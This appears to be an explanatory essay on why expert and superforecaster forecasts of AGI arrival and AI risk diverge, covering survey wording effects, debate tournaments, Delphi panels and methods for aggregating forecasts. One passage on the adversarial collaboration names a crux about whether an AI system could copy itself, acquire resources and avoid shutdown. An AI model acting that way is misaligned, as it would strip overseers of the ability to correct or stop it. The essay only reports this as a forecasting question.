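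On other questions LEAP asks members for a range as well as a best guess. This lets Murphy and colleagues measure how much of the panel's spread is uncertainty and how much is disagreement. If forecaster *i* expects an average value of μᵢ with variance σᵢ² (the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread), then for the panel as a whole

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

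The average of the σᵢ² measures the forecasters' own uncertainty, and the variance of the μᵢ measures disagreement between them. Across all the questions that allowed a range, uncertainty made up 49% of the total and disagreement 51%.

Two people on a panel forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. One expects 10% and the other 26%, each with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The average of their variances is 64. Their expectations each lie 8 points from the midpoint, so the variance between their expectations is also 64. The total variance is 128, which gives a standard deviation of about 11.3 points.

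Suppose they talk until both expect 18%, but neither becomes any surer. The standard deviation falls from 11.3 to 8, a drop of less than a third. The result is nearly the same for LEAP as a whole, so most of the spread would remain even if all its members expected the same value.

### Four months of argument

Before it set up LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether arguing leads people to agree. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, discusses the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

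Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, where they could discuss the questions and revise their answers. Next, the organisers put superforecasters and experts together in mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team read another team's written arguments, and its members could revise their answers once more.

The institute could pay participants for accuracy on questions that would be resolved within a few years. Questions about dates as distant as 2100 would be resolved too late for that, so it used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will forecast. It also offered rewards for persuading others.

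One question in the tournament was about AGI. As in LEAP, someone had to decide when AGI had arrived, and the organizers chose one person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-authored the survey of 2012 and 2013. Participants estimated the chance that he would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

Roughly 30 superforecasters also completed a follow-up survey, and their median answers were 1%, 21% and 75%. The 12 to 14 experts who completed it, including specialists in fields other than AI, gave median answers of 3%, 45.5% and 86%. The experts' median probability of AGI by 2050 was about twice the superforecasters', but the two groups' medians for AGI by the end of the century differed by only 11 percentage points.

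They were much further apart on what AI would do to people. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Differences over the arrival date can't account for a gap that large, since both groups thought AGI likely within the period. Most of it must come from what they expected to happen afterwards. (IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's result as "near 3 per cent", which is the experts' answer alone.)

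Few participants changed their minds during the four months. The gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of extinction was about as large after the debates as before, even though some rewards were for persuasion.

The tournament's forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. The answers of LEAP's superforecasters in 2026 imply a chance of around 40% by 2047, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 21% by 2050. These figures don't measure the change cleanly, because the people and definitions differ, and LEAP's forecasters were predicting a panel's vote while the tournament's were predicting Bostrom's opinion. But they do suggest that four years of new models changed superforecasters' views more than the tournament's four months of argument did.

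### The search for a crux

Participants in the tournament may not have engaged closely enough. The institute's next attempt was smaller and more intensive. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people with opposed views worked together for eight weeks. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides agree in advance on a joint piece of research instead of publishing rebuttals of each other.

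The "concerned" participants, all specialists in the field, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably final. The "skeptical" participants, mainly generalist superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers picked people for their disagreement, so this ratio of more than 150 to 1 is not a measure of how divided experts are in general. Because the two groups also differed in training, the project can't fully separate the effect of training from the effect of opinion.

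Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring the views of two disagreeing people closer together. The organisers wanted cruxes that would have answers by 2030. One of the strongest was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither side moved much towards the other. Participants expected the answer to one of the best cruxes, questions chosen for their power to settle the disagreement, to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. Even after learning that answer, they thought they would probably still disagree in 2030 almost as much as when they started.

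The concerned and skeptical groups agreed more when the question was broader and the period longer. Asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the skeptical group gave 30%. So the skeptics also saw a risk of very bad outcomes, but thought these would take longer to arrive or would mostly fall short of a catastrophe this century.

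This result is indirect evidence about arrival dates, because the two sides were arguing about danger. But the method would be easy to apply to dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 and someone who expects it in 2070 could look for the possible event before 2030 that would most narrow the gap between their forecasts, and estimate in advance how much each would change their forecast if it happened.

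### The Delphi method

In the tournament and the collaboration, people argued with opponents directly, which can make them defend a position they would otherwise have dropped. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, removes the confrontation. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit a panel and send each member the same questions.
2. Members answer separately and anonymously, usually with reasons.
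3. The organisers summarise the answers and reasons and send the summary to everyone, without names.
4. Members answer again, keeping or changing their earlier estimates.
5. The organisers repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without repercussions, and lets the famous one back down without anybody noticing.

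Suppose five panelists forecast AGI for 2032, 2036, 2045, 2060 and 2100. After reading one another's reasons, they change their forecasts to 2035, 2040, 2045, 2055 and 2070. The median is still 2045, but the range has shrunk from 68 years to 35. The panelists may have learned from each other, or the outliers may have moved towards the majority because they assumed it knew something. Either could produce the same dates, and only the written reasons could show which had happened, so a narrower range isn't evidence that the new forecasts are more accurate.

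MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the largest recent Delphi study in this area. They asked experts about risks from AI, but not when human-level AI would arrive. According to their press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), they recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, who completed three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over a five-year horizon, which the researchers chose because it was near enough for grounded judgments. A forecast of AGI in 2050 is for a date about five times as far ahead.

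Members assessed each risk twice, first under present trends and then assuming that governments and companies adopt cost-effective precautions. Under present trends, they judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results, which the study defined as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%. The researchers warn against combining these figures into one total, because the categories overlap.

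GlobeNewswire reports the panel's final judgments but no figures for each round, so we can't tell from the published results whether exchanging reasons narrowed the spread of judgments. The final answers were not unanimous. IDM reports that when members named their top three concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 23.5% chose the centralisation of power and 22.1% chose disinformation. After three rounds, the leading concern had about twice the 12.5% support it would have had if members had picked three of the 24 risks at random.

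(That can be partly a matter of how the study divided up the risks. Someone worried about AI-designed weapons might reasonably choose "dangerous capabilities" instead.)

The MIT panel also shows how much forecasts depend on who takes part. In LEAP's Wave 9, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and, if so, a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The MIT panel gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance by 2030. It was mostly forecasting far more deaths, though its threshold for financial losses was the same and it also counted some other harms. Unless the 18 risks overlap almost completely, its members were a good deal more worried than LEAP's. They specialise in assessing AI risk, and people tend to enter that field because they already think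 the danger is real.

### Why the disagreement persists

Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so different definitions and information can't fully explain the disagreement. LEAP's results fit this, since its members' professions made little difference to their answers.

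The two sides start from different but reasonable assumptions, which lead to very different first estimates. A skeptic might begin with a very low number because predictions of doom have nearly always failed. A worried specialist might start from the thought that building something more capable than ourselves is dangerous unless we know how to control it.

Probability theory shows why shared evidence then does so little. By Bayes' rule,

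new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose both sides of the collaboration see evidence with a ratio of 10 and agree completely on its strength. The skeptic goes from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned participant from 20% to about 71%. Both have followed the rule correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. To bring the skeptic up to the other side's original 20%, the evidence would need a ratio of more than 200.

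Two people can both be impressed by a new AI system and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if one takes the slow spread of electricity as a model and the other extrapolates from the recent growth in AI abilities.

Few events before 2030 are likely to supply evidence of that strength. A very surprising event probably won't happen, and nobody learns much from an event that everyone expected. Suppose a concerned participant's estimate is 20%, and she thinks a certain test result has a 10% chance. If the result would raise her estimate to 38%, its absence must lower it to 18%, because the average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal her current 20%. She therefore has a 90% chance of changing her estimate by only 2 points.

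METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, collected forecasts from experts and superforecasters on a three-fold acceleration in AI progress, measured by the growth of computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Both groups said that scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would barely change their forecasts, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. Evidence that AI outdid human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would matter more. Given such evidence, the groups' median estimates of the probability of this acceleration came close together, at 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

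That is much more encouraging than the 1 point in 20 from the adversarial collaboration, though METR's participants weren't selected for holding widely different views and were forecasting something much nearer. It also suggests where to look for cruxes about arrival dates. Some experts think AI systems that improve AI research will set off an explosion of capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP's fourth wave around that mechanism, as *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains.

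Superforecasters and experts in the tournament probably disagreed partly because each group distrusted the other's expertise. Superforecasters can point out that AI specialists have no special record of predicting the distant future, and that people who study catastrophe chose the subject because it worried them. Specialists can reply that superforecasters earned their title on short-range geopolitical questions, which is poor preparation for judging a new technology. But distrust between the two groups can't explain the disagreement within LEAP, where superforecasters and experts give almost the same median date for AGI and the experts still differ widely among themselves.

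Weak incentives are harder to assess. Nobody will be paid for a correct forecast about 2100, and reciprocal scoring rewards participants for knowing what the other group believes, even if they disagree with it. Specialists who have spent ten years publicly warning about AI, or dismissing the warnings, also have reputations to protect. LEAP's superforecasters, who have less reputation at stake, raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as the experts did, but they had started lower and may only have been catching up.

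## How the wording of the question changes the answer

Forecasts also depend on how a survey words its questions, and researchers can isolate this effect more easily than the effects of training or reputation. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, so any gap between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

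AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. In a fixed-probabilities question, respondents see 10%, 50% and 90%, and write the number of years until the milestone will be feasible with each probability. In a fixed-years question, they see several numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and write the percentage chance that the milestone will be reached by each. Every respondent keeps the same format throughout the survey, to avoid confusion.

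The format shouldn't matter, because the answers to both kinds of question are points on the same curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years.

In the 2023 round, people who were given probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. People who were given years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% within 20 years. These raw answers, which Adamczewski presents, differ by 20 percentage points for the same event and date.

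Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers to estimate the year by which human-level AI is 50% likely. The result was 2040 (17 years away) for the fixed-probabilities group and 2057 (34 years away) for the fixed-years group. The published date of 2047 lies between them because AI Impacts combines the two groups. Using only one format would have made the published date seven years earlier or ten years later, even with the same researchers holding the same opinions.

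This 17-year gap is larger than the much-discussed 13-year fall in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The difference in wording doesn't explain that fall, though, because AI Impacts used both formats in both rounds. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

Zhang and colleagues found an effect of similar size in 2019. They report in *Forecasting AI Progress* that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. The percentage comes from a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. In simplified form, theirs was

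log T = a + b × F + terms for the respondent's background

where T is the number of years until the respondent gives human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance, and F is 1 for the fixed-probabilities format and 0 for fixed years. Because the left side is a logarithm, changing the format multiplies T by e^b instead of adding a set number of years. "57% shorter" means that e^b is about 0.43. A researcher who would have said 40 years in one format would be expected to say about 17 in the other.

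The 57% is a cut in the waiting time and doesn't directly measure anyone's probability. It also describes typical answers rather than the group's combined date, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of the few people whose answers are in centuries. The simpler comparison, 17 years with 34, gives a cut of 50% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

When Zhang and colleagues analyzed the survey's design and the respondents' backgrounds together, the survey's format was the only significant predictor of a person's timeline. A first degree from Asia predicted 49% shorter timelines when they analyzed background alone, but it was no longer significant in the combined analysis. This doesn't show that background is irrelevant, but it is a reason not to treat these dates as settled professional judgments.

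The direction of the effect was the same in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, so there is little doubt that it exists, but its cause is less clear. One possible cause is that the fixed-probabilities format asks when the chance will reach 90%, which gives people who think human-level AI may never arrive no natural way to answer. In a fixed-years question, they could write 0%. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, used the fixed-probabilities format in a 2018 survey at three AI conferences. Of the 164 people who finished it, 15 gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, and some explained in the comments that they meant "never".

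Another possibility is that people without a firm view base their answers on the numbers in the question. Someone asked for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years might give percentages that rise gradually, such as 10%, 30% and 60%. Someone asked when the probability will reach 10%, 50% and 90% might give round numbers of years, such as 5, 20 and 50. Both would think their own answers reasonable and would not notice that they disagreed, though the first gives a 30% chance within 20 years and the second gives 50%.

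Nobody yet knows which format gives the better forecast, a point Gruetzemacher and colleagues also made about the 2016 survey. Since the two formats produce different answers about the same event, at least one of them must be skewing people's forecasts.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asks some respondents about tasks (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI) and others about occupations (full automation of labor, or FAOL). Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifts the forecast date by more than half a century, while changing the question's format shifts it by about 17 years.

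| Round | 50% year for HLMI (every task) | 50% year for FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but the FAOL date has shifted a lot. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date hardly changed. It then moved 48 years earlier in a single year.

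A gap in this direction makes no sense if people take the definitions literally, because machines that could do every task could do every job. FAOL might arrive before HLMI, or at the same time, but it shouldn't arrive long after. In symbols, for any year t,

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The 2023 answers break this rule badly. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Linear interpolation between those two points gives FAOL about a 15% chance by 2047.

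The same survey contains a smaller inconsistency of this kind. AI Impacts asked one group how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely humans' inability to control AI is to cause such an outcome, and the median answer was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could lead to that outcome.

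The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, though people often attribute the gap between their answers to a single changed word. Each difference suggests a possible explanation for the gap.

The most popular explanation for the gap is adoption: "full automation of labor" may make people think of firms replacing their workers, which takes longer than inventing the machines. The survey tells respondents to ignore adoption, but people don't always follow instructions. Adoption could explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it. Electricity took two to four decades to spread through American factories, and even a lag that long is shorter than the smallest gap in the table. A fixed lag would also separate the two curves by the same number of years at every probability. In 2023, the 10% years were only 10 years apart (2027 and 2037), while the 50% years were 69 years apart.

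A second difference is that AI Impacts asked only the HLMI group to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group could take account of wars, bans and economic collapse, which would make their date later, but disruption would have to be very likely to explain the gap. Even if a disruption were certain to prevent full automation before 2047, respondents would need to think it 70% likely to bring a 50% chance down to 15%, and few of them can have believed that.

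The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL group gave a date for all occupations, they dated four individual ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Grace and colleagues then asked them to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable and date that too. So when they reached the FAOL question, they already had a hard case in mind and had written down a late year for it. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first.

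If this is the cause, it isn't obvious which group gave the better answer. A question about "all occupations" requires thinking about the hardest one to automate, so the FAOL group may have been more careful. But they may also have focused on one unusually hard job and overestimated how long it would take to automate. AI Impacts could test whether this is the cause by asking a random half of the HLMI group to name the last task that will be automated, and estimate when, before they forecast HLMI.

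Physical work might also affect the answers. The phrase "machine intelligence" may make people think of reasoning and writing, whereas people who have just thought about surgeons and truck drivers will remember that jobs include physical tasks. But physical work alone seems unlikely to add half a century to the forecasts, since researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI at least an even chance of being able to fold laundry within ten years.

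People may also read "every task" as "nearly every task". Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast for a 50% chance was 25 years for 90% of tasks and 50 years for 99%, so respondents expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Someone who takes "every task" to mean 90% of tasks could easily give a date that is decades too early.

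That mistake would be harder to make with occupations. Suppose AI can do 99% of all tasks, each occupation consists of 100 tasks, and the 1% that AI can't do are scattered at random. The chance that AI can do every task in an occupation is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Nearly two thirds of occupations would still need a person for at least one task. So "AI can do practically everything" and "most jobs still can't be fully automated" may describe the same world, and respondents may have had that world in mind when they answered both questions.

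This loose reading of "every", together with the listing of occupations, seems to fit the evidence best, but it remains a guess. For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they began working in it, and extended that rate forward. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI figure of 24 than to the FAOL figure of 93. This doesn't settle the matter, because reaching human level in one research area is a much easier target than either HLMI or FAOL.

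Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the surveys were still unsure of the cause after the 2024 round, but thought the definitions and the way they posed the questions might contribute. Some people doubt that there is much to explain. A co-author of LEAP's first report has said it is reasonable to dispute whether "all tasks" and "all occupations" mean the same thing.

### Easier and harder targets

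Questions that set different thresholds should get different answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' respondents gave later dates for 99% of tasks than for 90%, and they were right to do so, because AI would reach 90% first. The same people answered both questions, so different samples can't explain the gap.

People seem to pay much less attention to how high the bar is when they see only one. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave new respondents the lower bar, machines that can do just over 90% of economically relevant tasks, and the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2060. They used the same method to calculate the 2016 respondents' date for machines that could do every task, and got 2058. The date for the easier target was two years later, when it should have been much earlier.

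This suggests that many respondents pictured something like "human-level AI" and gave little attention to the details of the definition. It isn't proof, because the two samples answered three years apart and nobody assigned the definitions at random.

Metaculus offers another comparison without random assignment. It has one question about "weakly general AI" and another about the "first general AI system". The February 2026 median of 2033 is for the second question, which has a stricter definition that includes robotics. Anyone can choose to answer either question, so a gap between the two medians reflects both the effect of the definition and differences between the people who answered. Still, a later date for the stricter definition would not be a sign that forecasters were confused.

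### LEAP's three scenarios

The first LEAP survey shows how a question's wording can cause problems after people have answered it. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say, at that time, that each level best matched what had happened.

In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement, the institute presented the answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

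Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a forecast of how many people will vote for something isn't a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%. Readers can't work out that chance from the vote share alone.

The forum writer titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Let p be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, R the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and N the share that she expects to choose it otherwise. The share she should expect overall is

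p × R + (1 − p) × N

If p is 23%, R is 85% and N is 20%, which are close to titotal's figures, the expected share is 35%, well above her actual probability. According to titotal, the institute scores these answers by squared error, which makes 35% the best answer. If it used absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, even though her beliefs would be the same.

The formula also converts a panelist's answer back into her own probability. If a panelist with the same opinion of her colleagues answered 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 5%. The published figure would equal her own probability if she expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, but few people expect that.

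Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question, with its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had misunderstood it, and titotal suspects many others did too. Some of them may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead. For those panelists, the institute's original description would be right by accident. The answers do not show which panelists did the calculation and which gave their own probability.

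Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can handle roughly half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours, and can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Household robots can load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help. Panelists could not choose a slower scenario. Bouchard argues that calling this one "slow" suggests it is the least progress people should expect, and so pushes their forecasts upward.

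Some parts of the slow scenario are more ambitious than others. Bouchard points out that Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032, but the robot in the scenario is clumsy and less capable. On software, the scenario now looks modest. By spring 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would be able to do eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. One of the report's authors replied to Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

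That author also argued that "best matching" covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario, and that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this. This answers the complaint that panelists had no option to choose for such outcomes. Anchoring, in which a suggested figure or starting point pulls people's estimates towards it, could still have affected their answers, because sophisticated people are subject to it too.

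To show how strong wording effects can be, Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The LEAP author replied that this happens because very small probabilities are particularly hard to measure. That seems fair, and the effect on a choice between three fairly likely scenarios should be much smaller. But measuring it would require giving a random half of the panel a second version of the question. The author said that LEAP was including tests of this kind.

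The institute conceded the point about its reporting. It first agreed to add the words "best matching", and by early December 2025 it had rewritten its description of the result. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. In that case it couldn't score a direct question about the speed of progress, but it could still count votes. Ezra Karger added that a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say. He also thought the error had no large effect on the report's findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

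Titotal accepts that one flawed question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the report, but notes that only a handful of the 18 were about AI progress in general. Titotal proposes asking panelists for their own probability of rapid progress and, separately, for a forecast of the panel's vote that the institute can score later. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI partly does this, since panelists gave an actual probability, though it was still about a vote.

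### Which effects are bias

A wording effect is bias when both versions of the question ask about the same event, because the two sets of answers can't both be right. The effect of asking with fixed years rather than fixed probabilities is clearly bias. Most of the gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is too, since FAOL, as defined, can't come decades after HLMI. Respondents who had different events in mind may each have been consistent, but then at least one group wasn't answering the question as written. But a later date for a harder target is a correct answer to a different question. LEAP's 23% was also an answer to a different question from the one the institute first reported.

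| Wording choice | Direction of the effect | Strength of the evidence | Bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | Later dates; 34 years against 17 for HLMI in 2023 | Strong: random assignment, same direction in four surveys | Yes |
| Every occupation instead of every task | Later dates, by 56 years in 2024 | Strong that the gap exists, weak on its cause | Mostly |
| A harder target instead of an easier one | Later dates; 50 years for 99% of tasks against 25 for 90% | Good when the same people answer both, weak across separate surveys | No |
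| A forecast of votes reported as a probability | Tends to overstate unlikely outcomes | Sound in logic, but the size is unknown | No, a reporting error |
| A "slow" scenario that already includes a lot of progress | Possibly towards faster progress | Weak: no comparison with another version | Yes, if it exists |

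## How many answers become one date

Even when everyone answers the same question, someone has to combine thousands of answers into one date, which can look like a prediction that none of the respondents made. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a news story about the 2023 AI Impacts survey, has a headline in which researchers predict the year AI will take control, but the story explains that the survey predicts no exact date. Sarma and colleagues call the survey's 2047 a "median estimate", which could suggest that half the respondents named an earlier year and half a later one.

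Grace and colleagues fitted 1,714 curves, each to one respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The average of these curves reaches 50% in 2047.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Before fitting anything, Grace and colleagues cleaned the data. They changed "2033" to 10 when a respondent had written the year instead of a number of years. Across all the milestones in the 2023 survey, they discarded about 8% of answers for faults such as a probability that fell over time. They kept answers such as "never" and entered them as 100,000,000 years.

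They then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times. If t is the number of years after the survey, the chance of arrival around t is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Adding up these chances from the survey date to any later year gives the cumulative probability for that year.

A respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 fits these answers well, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. But the curve also implies a 99% chance of HLMI within 100 years, which she never stated. She might have meant the remaining 10% as "in a few centuries" or "never".

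Every gamma curve starts at 0% on the survey date and eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent a belief that human-level AI may never arrive. The yearly chance of arrival also has at most one peak. A gamma curve therefore can't show both peaks in the forecast of someone who thinks present methods will either succeed within ten years or fail and leave the field stuck for a century.

The formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest total squared error. Adamczewski found that this method sometimes matches two answers and misses the third badly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to about one in 5,000. The squared error is still no larger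 than if the curve had turned 50% into 60%, because both are misses of about 10 percentage points.

Adamczewski prefers a measure called log loss,

−Σ [pᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)]

where the pᵢ are the respondent's probabilities and the qᵢ are the curve's. It heavily penalises a curve that treats something as nearly certain when the respondent didn't. He also tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass exactly through all three answers.

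He estimates that squared error fits more than 15% of the data extremely poorly, but neither change affected the combined curve much. He says he doesn't fully understand why, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

If AI Impacts simply reported the raw answers, it couldn't combine its two question formats. It would also struggle to compare rounds, because "within 20 years" meant by 2042 in one survey and by 2043 in the next.

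The curves matter most for years that the answers don't cover. In the fixed-years format, people forecasting full automation of labor (FAOL) gave its probability for years up to 50 years ahead, or 2073. At least 15% of them answered 0% even for that year. Any curve that stays near zero until 2073 fits such an answer, whether it rises in 2090 or in 4000. Adamczewski's alternative curves gave similar results to the gamma curves, but they were based on no more information about the years after 2073.

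### Mean, median and odds

Suppose five experts give 90%, 60%, 20%, 5% and 1% for the arrival of human-level AI by 2040. The mean is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (90 + 60 + 20 + 5 + 1) / 5 ≈ 35%

The median is the middle answer when you put them in order, here 20%. A less familiar rule, the geometric mean of odds, first converts each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). The experts' odds are 9, 1.5, 0.25, 0.053 and 0.010. Multiplying them and taking the fifth root gives

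O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) ≈ 0.28

and converting back with O / (1 + O) gives 22%.

The rules differ most in how they treat extreme answers. This is what happens if the most skeptical expert lowers her estimate:

| Rule | Her answer is 1% | Her answer is 0.01% | Her answer is 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 22% | 10% | 0% |

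When one of five forecasters lowers her answer from 1% to 0.01%, the mean hardly changes, though she now thinks the event a hundred times less likely. The median doesn't change at all, because her place in the order stays the same. The geometric mean of odds falls by more than half, and an answer of 0% would take it to zero whatever the other four think. That sensitivity is useful if she has good grounds for such a low number, but not if she is overconfident or careless.

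Many AI Impacts respondents answered 0% or 100%, so the geometric mean of odds doesn't give a usable result on the survey's raw data. One fix is to set limits and move any answer outside them to the nearest limit. Adamczewski found that with limits of about 10% and 90%, the result roughly matches the ordinary mean. The five experts' answers show the same effect. Raising the 5% and the 1% to 10% moves their geometric mean of odds from 22% to 35%. Using the ordinary mean is therefore a bit like treating every answer below 10% as 10%. Adamczewski considers that quite extreme, because half the respondents had to say when the chance would reach exactly 10% and 90%.

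You could also combine years instead of probabilities, but their mean isn't useful. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. If "never" counts as 100 million years, fewer than one such answer in a hundred is enough to produce that mean.

The median avoids this problem, and it gives the same curve whether you combine years or probabilities. Saying that at least half the experts put the chance by 2060 at 50% or more is the same as saying that at least half have a 50% year of 2060 or earlier. Adamczewski chose the median for this convenience.

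In the survey data, the median is lower than the mean in the early years and higher in the later ones. Suppose the five experts give 99%, 95%, 80%, 40% and 10% for arrival by 2080. Their median is 80% and their mean is 65%, whereas for 2040 the mean was higher. The median therefore rises more steeply, which makes the group look surer of the date than the mean does.

### Adamczewski's combined forecast

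For his preferred curve, Adamczewski uses the median and his flexible curves, and combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations. He compares it with the two curves from the original method.

| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation (FAOL), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
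| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% year for FAOL is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published, a small difference beside the others here.)

His 50% year is 26 years later than the published date for HLMI, and nearly all of that difference comes from adding the occupation answers. When he kept the two questions separate and used his own curves and the median, the 50% years were very similar to the original ones.

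The choice between mean and median matters more at the far end of the curve. Averaging the curves for the two questions would have put the 80% year somewhere between 2110 and 2843. The median puts it at 2103, before that range begins. This is because the median can reach 80% as soon as half the respondents do, while the average can't reach it until people who expect FAOL extremely late, or never, start to give it a real chance.

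Adamczewski is moderately confident about combining the questions, but he has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean, so his 80% year deserves less weight than it might seem to.

He argues for combining them because people will repeat a single date anyway, and it should reflect both questions. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a result for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those reported only HLMI, and one reported both. AI Impacts had asked more than twice as many people about tasks as about occupations, so he resampled the occupation answers to give the two questions equal weight.

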